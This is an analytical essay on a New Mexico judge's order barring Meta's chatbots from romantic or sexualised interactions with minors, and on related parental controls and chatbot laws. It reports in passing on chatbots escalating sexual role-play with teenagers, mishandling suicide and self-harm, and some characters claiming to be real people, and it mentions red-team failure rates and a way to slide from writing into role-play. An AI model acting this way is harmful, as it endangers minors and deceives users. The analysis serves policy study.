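The judgment cites one witness on chatbots, Brian Levine, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who testified as an expert on online child exploitation. On 7 May he described how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and the dangers this poses to users under 18. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court cites about eight pages of this testimony, from a trial transcript of more than 21,000 pages. *Meta has ability to verify users' age, reduce CSAM* (Hughes, 2026) covers the rest of his testimony that day, which was mostly about age checks and keeping adults away from children.

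Biedscheid relied on this testimony for his finding, in paragraph 33, that the harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extends to people using its chatbots in a sexualised way. The finding immediately follows two paragraphs about algorithms that recommend children's accounts to predators. He did not estimate how often such chats happen or name any child in New Mexico who had been in one. He had much more evidence about social media in general, including an expert's estimate that one in ten of the state's children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media.

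The judge also did not use the most striking chatbot evidence from the jury trial, the failure rates in Meta's red-team report. He cited Damon McCoy, who had presented those rates, only on addictive design. The dispute over whether Meta had released the tested product therefore had no visible effect on the outcome.

This is thin support for an order, and Meta could say so on appeal. The harm had to be ongoing or highly probable, yet Meta had announced in January that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters. Biedscheid did not discuss the suspension. But Levine had answered a similar point about Teen Accounts, Instagram's restricted accounts for minors. When Meta's lawyer Daniel Dorris suggested that these might already have made teenagers much safer, Levine replied that Meta should then find it easy to comply with an order to keep them. Hughes reported him as saying that without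 an order, Meta could change its protections whenever it wanted. That answer applies even more strongly to the suspension, because Meta had described it as temporary and teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant.

### Why the judge expected misuse

Biedscheid explained the chatbot order in two short paragraphs. Meta had spent considerable time in both trials showing how often teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools. Yet the company, he wrote, expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as instructed. He thought misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected", whether users acted out of malice or mischief.

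The argument is effective because it uses Meta's own evidence. Meta told the court how determined teenagers are to evade its rules, so it can't easily claim that nobody would try to get a chatbot to talk about sex. The argument also weakens Meta's 2025 complaint that the Wall Street Journal's tests were too contrived to matter, since Meta itself said that teenagers contrive ways around rules.

Still, a company can foresee misuse without being responsible for preventing all of it. Carmakers know that people will speed, but courts don't order them to build cars that can't speed. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because cars don't prompt drivers to speed, whereas the Journal found chatbots that escalated sexual role-play themselves. "Misuse" is also an odd word for a 15-year-old replying to a character that has started flirting. The order covers that case because it applies no matter who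 began the romance.

The judgment makes no finding on the state's claim that Zuckerberg drove the rejection of his staff's advice on chatbots. Its 201 paragraphs do not name him or mention the warnings that Meta's safety staff wrote in early 2024. Biedscheid did not need to decide who had overruled whom. The statutory nuisance claim required proof that Meta had acted knowingly, but he could find that knowledge in company documents, such as a 2020 presentation on why teenagers' brains make them vulnerable to rewards. On chatbots, he relied on Meta's arguments in court.

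### The two prohibitions

In paragraph 159, the judge orders Meta to "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from engaging in romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexualised or romantic interaction with anyone under 18.

The first prohibition is stricter than any limit reported in the 2024 messages because it covers 17-year-olds as well as younger teenagers, and romance as well as explicit talk. The second covers the under-18 personas that Ravi Sinha and Antigone Davis had objected to. Davis had asked for a ban on creating such characters, but the order bans only a kind of conversation with them, as Zuckerberg reportedly wanted. Users may still be able to create a teenage character, provided that no adult can have a romance with it.

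The order does not require the off switch for parents that staff had "pushed hard" for. Meta has to publicise its parental controls in an educational campaign, but Biedscheid did not require any particular control for chatbots. An effective ban on romance would make the switch less urgent, but parents might still want it for other reasons, such as the chatbots' replies about dieting and self-harm, which the chatbot order does not address.

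Biedscheid did not define "romantic" or "sexualized". The order clearly covers a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old it loves her. It probably doesn't cover one that helps her write a Valentine's card, since the romance is with somebody else. It is less clear whether the order covers a chatbot that reads Romeo's lines at her request while she practises Juliet's for a school play.

The word "discusses" in the second prohibition is a bigger problem because, read literally, it covers a mother who asks a chatbot how to talk to her 16-year-old about his girlfriend, and an adult who wants to talk about being abused as a child. Biedscheid almost certainly didn't mean to prohibit either conversation. But Meta has to turn his sentence into instructions for a model, and if it fears penalties for allowing too much, it may well block conversations like these.

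The word "prevent" also sets a strict standard. Elsewhere in the judgment, Biedscheid often required effort rather than a guaranteed result. For example, Meta must use "reasonable best efforts" to develop a model for detecting children under 13. The chatbot order has no such qualification, although training cannot make a language model refuse every time. If New Mexico's teenagers had 200,000 chats a month with Meta's chatbots and one in 10,000 became romantic (both numbers are invented), Meta would break the order 20 times a month even with a very good guardrail.

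The judgment sets no automatic penalty for this. The state would have to return to court and ask for further relief or penalties, and Biedscheid could then consider how hard Meta had tried. The safest way for Meta to comply is an age gate, provided it knows which users are minors.

### A 15-year-old who registered as 19

Suppose a 15-year-old in Albuquerque registered on Instagram as a 19-year-old and can chat with a character whose creator wrote it as a girlfriend. Meta has no reason to restrict the chat based on his registered age.

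Age prediction might identify a boy who falsely says he is 19. Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep improving its age-prediction models in New Mexico and to look through profiles, images, posts and comments for signs that users have admitted to a different age. A birthday photograph or a comment about starting ninth grade could reveal that the boy is younger. If Meta then believes that he is under 18 but can't tell his exact age, it has to treat him as a minor until he proves otherwise. The first prohibition applies from then on, and Meta has to stop the girlfriend character's romance with him or make the character unavailable to him. He can appeal, but he has no genuine document showing that he is 19.

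Several of the other age measures would not affect a supposed 19-year-old, because they are aimed at children under 13. Meta must ask for proof of age when it predicts that a user is under 13, and must mark the account for deletion if no proof arrives within 30 days. Schools will get a portal for reporting suspected under-13s. No similar measure requires Meta to ask a supposed 19-year-old for identification.

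If age prediction misses him, Instagram continues to treat him as an adult, and the girlfriend character can go on flirting. If he mentions that he is 15, though, Meta would have to stop the romance whether or not he is telling the truth. The first prohibition protects him if he is a minor, and the second arguably covers an adult pretending to be one. This would close the gap that the Journal found in April 2025, when stating a young age often made no difference. But a boy who wants the chat to continue has good reason not to mention his age.

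Whether Meta would then be breaking the order is debatable. Biedscheid limited his rule on push notifications to "known or estimated" accounts of minors, but his chatbot order covers users under 18 without that qualification. On its wording, Meta would be in breach even though its software took the boy for an adult. Meta could reply that the judge adopted the company's own proposals on age checks while calling them "far from ideal or sufficient", and so must have expected some teenagers to get past them. He would probably hesitate to punish Meta for every mistake made by a system he knew was imperfect when he accepted it.

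Levine had recommended something stricter. He said Meta already used facial recognition to check ages on Facebook Dating and could extend it to its other services. Biedscheid asked whether the technology was accurate enough. Levine cited a claim by Yoti, which checks ages for Meta, that its product was 99% accurate in recognising children aged six to 12 as under 13. That figure doesn't measure how well the product detects a 15-year-old who says he is 19, which is much harder because the two ages look more alike in a photograph.

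Biedscheid did not order face scans, partly because federal privacy law restricts collecting personal information from children under 13, and scanning everyone would inevitably include some of them. He also thought it unfair to require scans only of Meta's users, since they could move to other apps. The order left out Levine's proposal for an independent annual audit of how easily users get around the age limits. Without an audit, the public may never learn how often the software misses teenagers like this boy.

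### Where the order applies and for how long

The chatbot order protects teenagers in New Mexico only. Biedscheid set no deadline for Meta to carry it out, and PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that the company had no deadline for the new safeguards in general. However, the compliance period began on the day of the judgment, so Meta might not be free to delay.

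The order lasts five years. That period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a supersedeas bond, which guarantees that the winning side will be paid if the appeal fails. Otherwise it keeps running. A two-year pause would move the end of the order from August 2031 to August 2033. Meta would probably not have to follow the chatbot order during the pause, since the period defines how long its duties last, although Biedscheid did not say so explicitly.

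Meta must report on its compliance by 30 June and 31 December each year and file the reports in the case. Meta will report on itself because Biedscheid refused to appoint the monitor the state wanted. According to Gioino, that monitor could have investigated Meta's internal systems and received confidential reports from its employees. This would have been especially useful for chatbots, since the public learned of the safety staff's objections only through a lawsuit.

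Judge Biedscheid explained his refusal with an analogy from Meta's lawyers, who had compared the company to a factory. They argued that a court may order a polluter to stop polluting but should not make it pay for every cancer patient's treatment for the next 15 years (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*). Biedscheid accepted the comparison and wrote that a factory monitor usually measures known pollutants against set levels, while the state's monitor would also have chosen the pollutants and the levels, and might have told the owner what to manufacture.

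Biedscheid preferred "objective, identifiable requirements" that the state could enforce by returning to court. This approach suits the ban on nighttime push notifications, because anyone with a phone can check whether Meta obeys. It suits the chatbot rules less well, because outsiders don't see private chats and the word "romantic" is vague. The state could test the chatbots with decoy accounts, as it did with Facebook and Instagram in 2023. Biedscheid also left open the possibility of appointing a monitor for any single requirement that keeps causing disputes.

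The order does not cover WhatsApp. Biedscheid found that the app did not contribute to the nuisance, because it doesn't recommend people or content to teenagers. He also thought the benefits of its encryption outweighed the risks. Neither reason has much to do with chatbots. Meta has offered AI characters on WhatsApp too, and a flirtatious reply from one is the same there as on Instagram, whether or not the app recommends strangers.

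The judgment does not mention the separate Meta AI app. Paragraph 159 refers to "Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots" without naming a platform, which could include the app. But Biedscheid had listed Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp as the relevant platforms, and wrote that his abatement orders apply to the first two. It seems more likely that the order does not cover the app, because courts are reluctant to punish a company for breaking an order that did not clearly cover its conduct. In that case, a New Mexico teenager whom a chatbot refuses on Instagram could try again in the Meta AI app without Meta breaking the order. The state could ask the judge to clarify.

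### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Meta argued that Section 230 protected it from the nuisance claim. Under the test New Mexico's courts use, a company is immune if it runs an interactive computer service and the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information that came from another party.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court rejected the defence because the state's claim concerned the design of Meta's platforms, not what users had posted. Biedscheid found no binding precedent and relied on decisions from elsewhere. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snapchat from a claim that its speed filter and reward system together encouraged dangerous behaviour. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that TikTok was not immune from certain claims after its algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video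 to a ten-year-old, who died. The court regarded the algorithm's recommendations as TikTok's own expressive activity.

Biedscheid was more cautious when he chose the remedies. Infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms affect how users see other people's posts, so he thought restricting them might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He did not restrict them, partly for that reason and partly because Meta's competitors also use them. For minors, he restricted notifications and counts of "likes", which are further removed from content.

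Biedscheid relied on infinite scroll and the algorithms to find that Meta had created a nuisance, then declined to order changes to them because of laws that Meta had cited in its defence. On appeal, Meta can argue that a company should not be liable for a feature that a court may not change. The state can reply that liability depended on the effect of the design as a whole, and that a judge may choose the remedies that interfere least with speech.

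He did not apply either law to the chatbots, which raise different questions. Section 230 covers information from "another information content provider", but when a chatbot character tells a 15-year-old that it loves her, Meta's model has written the sentence. Section 230 would probably not protect Meta even if somebody else had designed the character, perhaps as a devoted boyfriend, because the statute's definition of a provider includes anyone even partly responsible for creating the content. Meta would have a stronger defense if the chatbot had only repeated text that a user had written.

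The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. If a chatbot's words don't come from someone else, Meta loses its Section 230 defence, but the words may then be Meta's own speech, which helps its free-speech defence. The order also bans romantic conversation, which is specific content, although Biedscheid wrote that his decision did not seek to prohibit "specific advertising or content". His version of the factory analogy treats content as the product and harm to children as the pollution, but when a chatbot declares its love to a child, the content is itself the harm.

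The state has two good answers. First, nobody at Meta chose the words of any particular reply, so a court might treat the reply as the behaviour of a product and not as anyone's speech. Second, American courts have long let governments keep some sexual material from minors that adults may see, although mild romance usually falls outside that category. Both answers support the first prohibition more than the second, which restricts what adults may discuss. An appeals court could narrow the rule for adults and leave the rule for minors in place.

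### The appeal and the first report

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the effects of the nuisance, $420 million of it for treatment. The state had asked for $953 million. None of the fund's five categories is specifically for harm from chatbots.

A Meta spokesperson told Source NM that the company would appeal. Torrez said an appeal could take "months, if not years" and that he would urge the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime. The appeals court will have few close precedents because the ruling applies what Zweifel-Keegan called a first-of-its-kind theory of liability.

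Before the May trial, Meta had already argued that the state had not proved the elements of a public nuisance and that New Mexico's nuisance law did not allow the kind of payment Torrez wanted, according to MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority* (2026). In June it complained that the state had denied it due process by asking for new restrictions after the evidence had closed. The state replied that it had changed its terms only in line with the judge's guidance and that the trial evidence supported everything it wanted, according to MLex's *New Mexico AG defends post-trial submission in social media harm case* (2026). If the chatbot restriction was among the late requests, Meta's complaint could matter a good deal on appeal, because Biedscheid wrote so little about the evidence for that restriction.

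In its August briefing for state lawmakers, Torrez's office, the New Mexico Department of Justice, listed ten reforms from the judgment but did not include the chatbot order. But when Meta settled with 51 other attorneys general later that month, Torrez told Fortune (2026) that the deal fell short of what New Mexico had won, and his first example was the state's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors".

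On 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a separate case about misleading Facebook users on privacy and other matters (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

Meta's first compliance report under Biedscheid's order is due by 31 December 2026, unless an appeal and a bond suspend the deadline before then. The report must cover the status and progress of every measure he ordered, including the two chatbot prohibitions.

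## January to December 2026: Meta's controls and the laws on companion chatbots

Biedscheid's order protects only teenagers in New Mexico. Elsewhere, what a 15-year-old can do with Meta's chatbots depends mostly on restrictions that Meta chose for itself and could lift.

### What teenagers can use

By about May 2026, Meta had removed new chats with AI characters and links to AI Studio for users under 18, though teenagers could still chat with the Meta AI assistant, according to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. The page also states that the assistant will not engage in romantic or sexual conversations with teenagers. This is a much broader restriction than the one Zuckerberg reportedly wanted in 2024, which covered only explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. Meta's April announcement, *Helping Parents Understand the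 Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), was more cautious. It described a "goal" that the assistant should not give answers unsuited to a film for ages 13 and over.

Meta said in January that characters would return for teenagers once it had built a new version, but they do not appear to have returned. The American Bazaar (2026) reported in April that Meta's plans to let parents block characters or turn them off had "since shifted", and the changes Meta announced in October concerned the assistant.

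Parents also do not appear to have the promised switch for turning off the characters. They don't need it while the characters are closed to teenagers, and the closure protects more teenagers than the switch would have, because it doesn't depend on parents finding a setting. But the broader switch that staff had asked for in 2024 would still be useful, since the assistant is the only Meta chatbot teenagers can still use.

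### What parents can see

In April, Meta began letting parents who supervise a teenager's account see a list of topics the teenager had asked the assistant about over the past seven days, under headings such as School, Entertainment, or Health and Wellbeing. Parents cannot read the messages or the replies. The list has at most ten topics, and the teenager can see it too. A topic appears even if the assistant refused to answer.

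The headings are very broad. In an example on Meta's help page, a teenager's question about how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him would appear under Relationships. That heading also covers couples, self-identity and "interactions with AI", so a girl who asked the assistant to be her boyfriend would probably produce the same entry. According to the help page, a parent who taps a heading sees every possible sub-topic under it, whichever one the teenager raised, although The American Bazaar reported that tapping gave "a more detailed breakdown". Very short messages may produce no topic.

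This vagueness gives children some privacy. If a boy asks whether he might be gay, his question also appears as "Relationships", which helps him if his parent would punish him for asking. But for a parent worried about a chatbot romance, the list is little more than a reason to start a conversation, which is largely how Meta presents it.

The tool launched first on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil, with other countries to follow within weeks. Each app shows only the chats that took place in it. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* that in July Meta added alerts for parents whose children talk to the assistant about suicide or self-harm. These alerts address the most dangerous failures in Common Sense Media's 2025 tests more directly than a weekly list could.

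Meta's parental controls did not cover the separate Meta AI app until 5 October. Parents can now see topics there too, and can move a teenager from the default setting to a stricter one called Limited Content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the expansion as global. Limited Content is the closest setting to the control that staff wanted in 2024, but it only limits what teenagers can discuss with the AI and does not stop the conversations.

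All these tools work only if a parent has set up supervision. Meta said in April that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the number. A rise from 2% to 5% of teenagers, for example, would still leave 95% without these tools.

### Little evidence on how well the restrictions work

Meta published no failure rates with its April announcement. Common Sense Media's last reported retest was in September 2025, before Meta closed the characters and introduced the new parental tools, so it cannot show whether either measure works. The red-team figures from the New Mexico trial are even older, and Meta disputes that they describe a product it released.

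Testing the restrictions would not be difficult. Testers could open some accounts with a 15-year-old's birth date and others with a 19-year-old's, use the second group as a 15-year-old would, and record how long Meta took to notice. They could then try to start a romance with the assistant from each account, in both short and long conversations. The second group would be more informative, because finding teenagers who registered as adults is harder than closing the characters to those who gave their real age. Until someone publishes such a test, the case that teenagers are safer than in 2025 depends mainly on the closure of the characters, and it is a good case for teenagers who gave their real age.

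### California's law

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Meta's AI characters fit that description, and its assistant may too, since it remembers earlier chats.

The law requires an operator to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The operator must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the minor or directly telling the minor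 to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The sexual provision is narrow. A chatbot can tell a 15-year-old it loves her without breaking any of these rules, and written sexual role-play may also be allowed if the chatbot produces no image and does not tell her to do anything. Much of what Meta's leaked standards permitted in 2025 would still be lawful under this provision. The duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, so they would not protect a boy who registered as 19.

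Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025 and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill, Assembly Bill 1064. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexually explicit conversation. Newsom objected that it might amount to a ban on minors' use of the technology. He was probably right about the effect, since no developer can completely rule out such failures.

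Other states have followed. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August. Ambrose wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, and warned that a patchwork of laws would make compliance harder without protecting children.

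Companies are also helping to write the rules. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that they were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. The wording matters to Meta because a law that covers only chatbots with personas would restrict its characters, which it has already closed to teenagers, but not its assistant, which teenagers can still use.

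### The federal inquiry, other lawsuits and the settlement

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, opened its inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The Commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and enforce their age limits.

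The question about approving characters bears on the dispute over Zuckerberg, because a full answer from Meta might show who made the final decision. But the inquiry is a study, not a prosecution, and much of what companies submit stays confidential. Such studies are also slow, so this one may well still be running. The Commission began its earlier study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and issued its report in September 2024.

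The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025 over fraudulent advertising and child safety, relying partly on the leaked chatbot rules. Both that complaint and the Commission's orders came before the New Mexico messages were released in January 2026, so neither could have cited them.

Most attorneys general settled with Meta instead. In August 2026, Meta announced an agreement with 51 of them in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). The agreement ended a trial over social media addiction, and ABC News' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026) described its effects on Instagram and Facebook. Torrez complained that the deal fell short of his ban on romantic chatbots, which suggests that it has no equally direct restriction. If so, New Mexico is unusual in having a court order that requires Meta to follow a rule it applies voluntarily elsewhere.

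### The federal bills

The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, is the strictest of the main federal proposals. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, with parents of children who had died or harmed themselves in the room (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The committee reported it to the full Senate on 11 May (U.S. Senate, 2026). It was still waiting for a vote at the end of June (ITIF, 2026), and there is no sign that it has become law since.

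Hawley's revised U.S. Senate bill, the *GUARD Act* (2026), would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. It defines these as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also show lasting affection, respond to a user's emotional disclosures, or present a persistent character. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Owners could prove their age with government identification, a bank or app-store account backed by such identification, or another "commercially reasonable method", but not by typing in a birth date. Each violation could cost up to $250,000.

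For a 15-year-old who registered on Instagram as 19, this would be a much bigger obstacle than the New Mexico order. He could not open a companion without proof of age, even if Meta noticed nothing suspicious in his posts. The bill might also cover the assistant. If he tells it that he feels worthless and it responds with sympathy, the exchange arguably simulates emotional interaction and involves an emotional disclosure. Meta would then have to check ages for the assistant too, or make its responses less sympathetic.

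The bill also makes it an offence to make a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. Internal warnings like those of Sinha and Davis would be valuable evidence under such a law, because a company whose safety staff had objected in writing could hardly claim it did not know. The offence does not cover mild romance, which the bill would prevent only by keeping minors off the chatbots.

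Other senators have proposed less drastic bills. One from Senators Kim and Husted would require safeguards for parents and prohibit romantic interactions between chatbots and children, without banning companions, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Of these proposals, the Kim-Husted bill most resembles Biedscheid's first prohibition. In June, Senators Curtis and Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader framework for safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

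On 29 June the House approved the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Along with many provisions on social media, the bill would require parental controls for chatbots and let states keep stricter laws. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that in August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

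The two chambers had not reconciled their bills by 9 October. They mainly disagreed about whether platforms should have a legal duty to prevent certain harms, an issue members on both sides treated as non-negotiable, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Supporters hoped for a compromise after the November elections. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft on AI safety would override state AI laws. The draft could weaken California's law, depending on its wording. The New Mexico order might be safer because it rests on the old doctrine of nuisance, not on an AI statute.

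The New Mexico messages have had little visible influence on this debate. The GUARD Act's findings name no company. The closest remark in Roll Call's coverage of the House vote came from law professor Mary Graw Leary, who said that companies' "own internal documents" had made them aware of harms, but she was referring to social media companies in general. The August 2025 leak had a much clearer influence, since Hawley and the attorneys general explicitly responded to it.

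### What each approach needs and costs

Lawmakers and Meta are choosing among roughly four ways to protect teenagers, and most proposals combine them.

| Approach | Example | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by age | GUARD Act | Reliable proof of age | Adults' privacy; access for older teenagers |
| Content limits | New Mexico's order | A model that recognises romance, and knowledge of the user's age | Harmless conversations that the model blocks by mistake |
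| Parental control | KIDS Act; Meta's topic list | A parent who sets it up and uses it | Teenagers' privacy from their parents |
| Disclosure | California's reminders | A user who will act on the information | Very little |

Age prediction would ask fewer adults for proof of age than the GUARD Act would, but it would miss some minors. In an invented example, 10,000 people who say they are adults use AI characters, and 500 of them are minors. If age prediction finds 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 4% of the adults, Meta would identify 400 minors, miss 100, and ask 380 adults for proof. Under the GUARD Act, all 9,500 adults would have to prove their age, 25 times as many, mainly to catch the 100 minors whom the software missed. Some of those minors would still get through with a parent's identification. Whether the extra checks are justified depends on how badly a companion chatbot can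 harm the minors whom the software misses, and nobody has measured that harm well.

A ban would also take away something that half of teenagers regularly used by October 2025, according to Ortutay. It would be hardest on older teenagers, because it would treat someone three months short of 18 like a nine-year-old, although the two face quite different risks from a flirtatious chatbot. A staged limit, like the one Zuckerberg reportedly vetoed at first, would restrict 17-year-olds less. But Meta would need to tell a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old, which is harder than telling a child from an adult.

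Content limits let a teenager keep the useful parts of a chatbot, but the line is hard to draw. According to Meta's help page, the assistant is supposed to refuse romantic conversation with teenagers, yet "romantic writing" is one of the listed topics that parents might see. It is fine for the assistant to help a teenager write a love story but not to take part in one, and a teenager can move the conversation from writing to role-play a sentence at a time.

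Parental controls work only for families that use them, and the children at greatest risk may be those whose parents supervise them least. But an off switch does not restrict adults, require identity documents or depend on how well a model detects romantic conversation.

Disclosure changes little about a chatbot, so it is easy to provide but offers weak protection. A 15-year-old who chose a character from a menu usually knows it is a machine, and a reminder every three hours will not make the flirting less appealing. Disclosure is more useful when a character claims to be a real person, as some did to Common Sense Media's testers.

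### Objections and replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, accepts that some chatbots have behaved badly with minors but opposes the GUARD Act. Its best argument is that identity checks would exclude the millions of Americans who have no current government ID or account at a major bank, and that others would give up lawful conversations rather than link them to their names. Adults tell companion chatbots very private things, so a leak linking names to accounts would be unusually damaging.

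The bill's supporters can point to its privacy rules. Companies could collect only the minimum data needed to check age or comply with the law, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could not share or sell it. These rules reduce the danger but do not remove it, because a company has to hold the data at least briefly, and anyone who steals it could keep it past the retention limits.

EFF also argues that vague definitions and large fines will lead small developers to shut minors out of harmless products, and that a customer-service bot could count as a companion just for being sympathetic. The customer-service argument is weaker than it sounds, because the bill exempts bots that can answer only within a narrow purpose, which covers most customer service. The worry about general assistants is better founded, because sympathy towards an unhappy teenager might be enough to bring one under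 the ban.

ITIF objects that companions can serve minors as therapists, tutors or coaches, and that a ban takes the decision away from parents. EFF gives the example of a family that wants an isolated teenager to practise conversation. Parents do generally make such decisions, and the bill has no exception for parental consent. But the products in Common Sense Media's 2025 tests handled conversations about suicide and self-harm badly, which weakens the case for using them as therapists, and tutoring does not require a chatbot that simulates affection. The argument for parental choice is stronger than the argument from benefits, and it supports giving parents a way to turn companions off as much as a way to permit them.

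EFF has also objected to parental-control laws. In July, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) opposed another bill. Free-speech groups also criticise the House bill. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the First Amendment does not let the government "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". Her objection fits apps where people talk to each other better than it fits chatbots, where only one person is in the conversation. Leary criticised the same bill as too weak, arguing that companies would use its standard to defend themselves in court.
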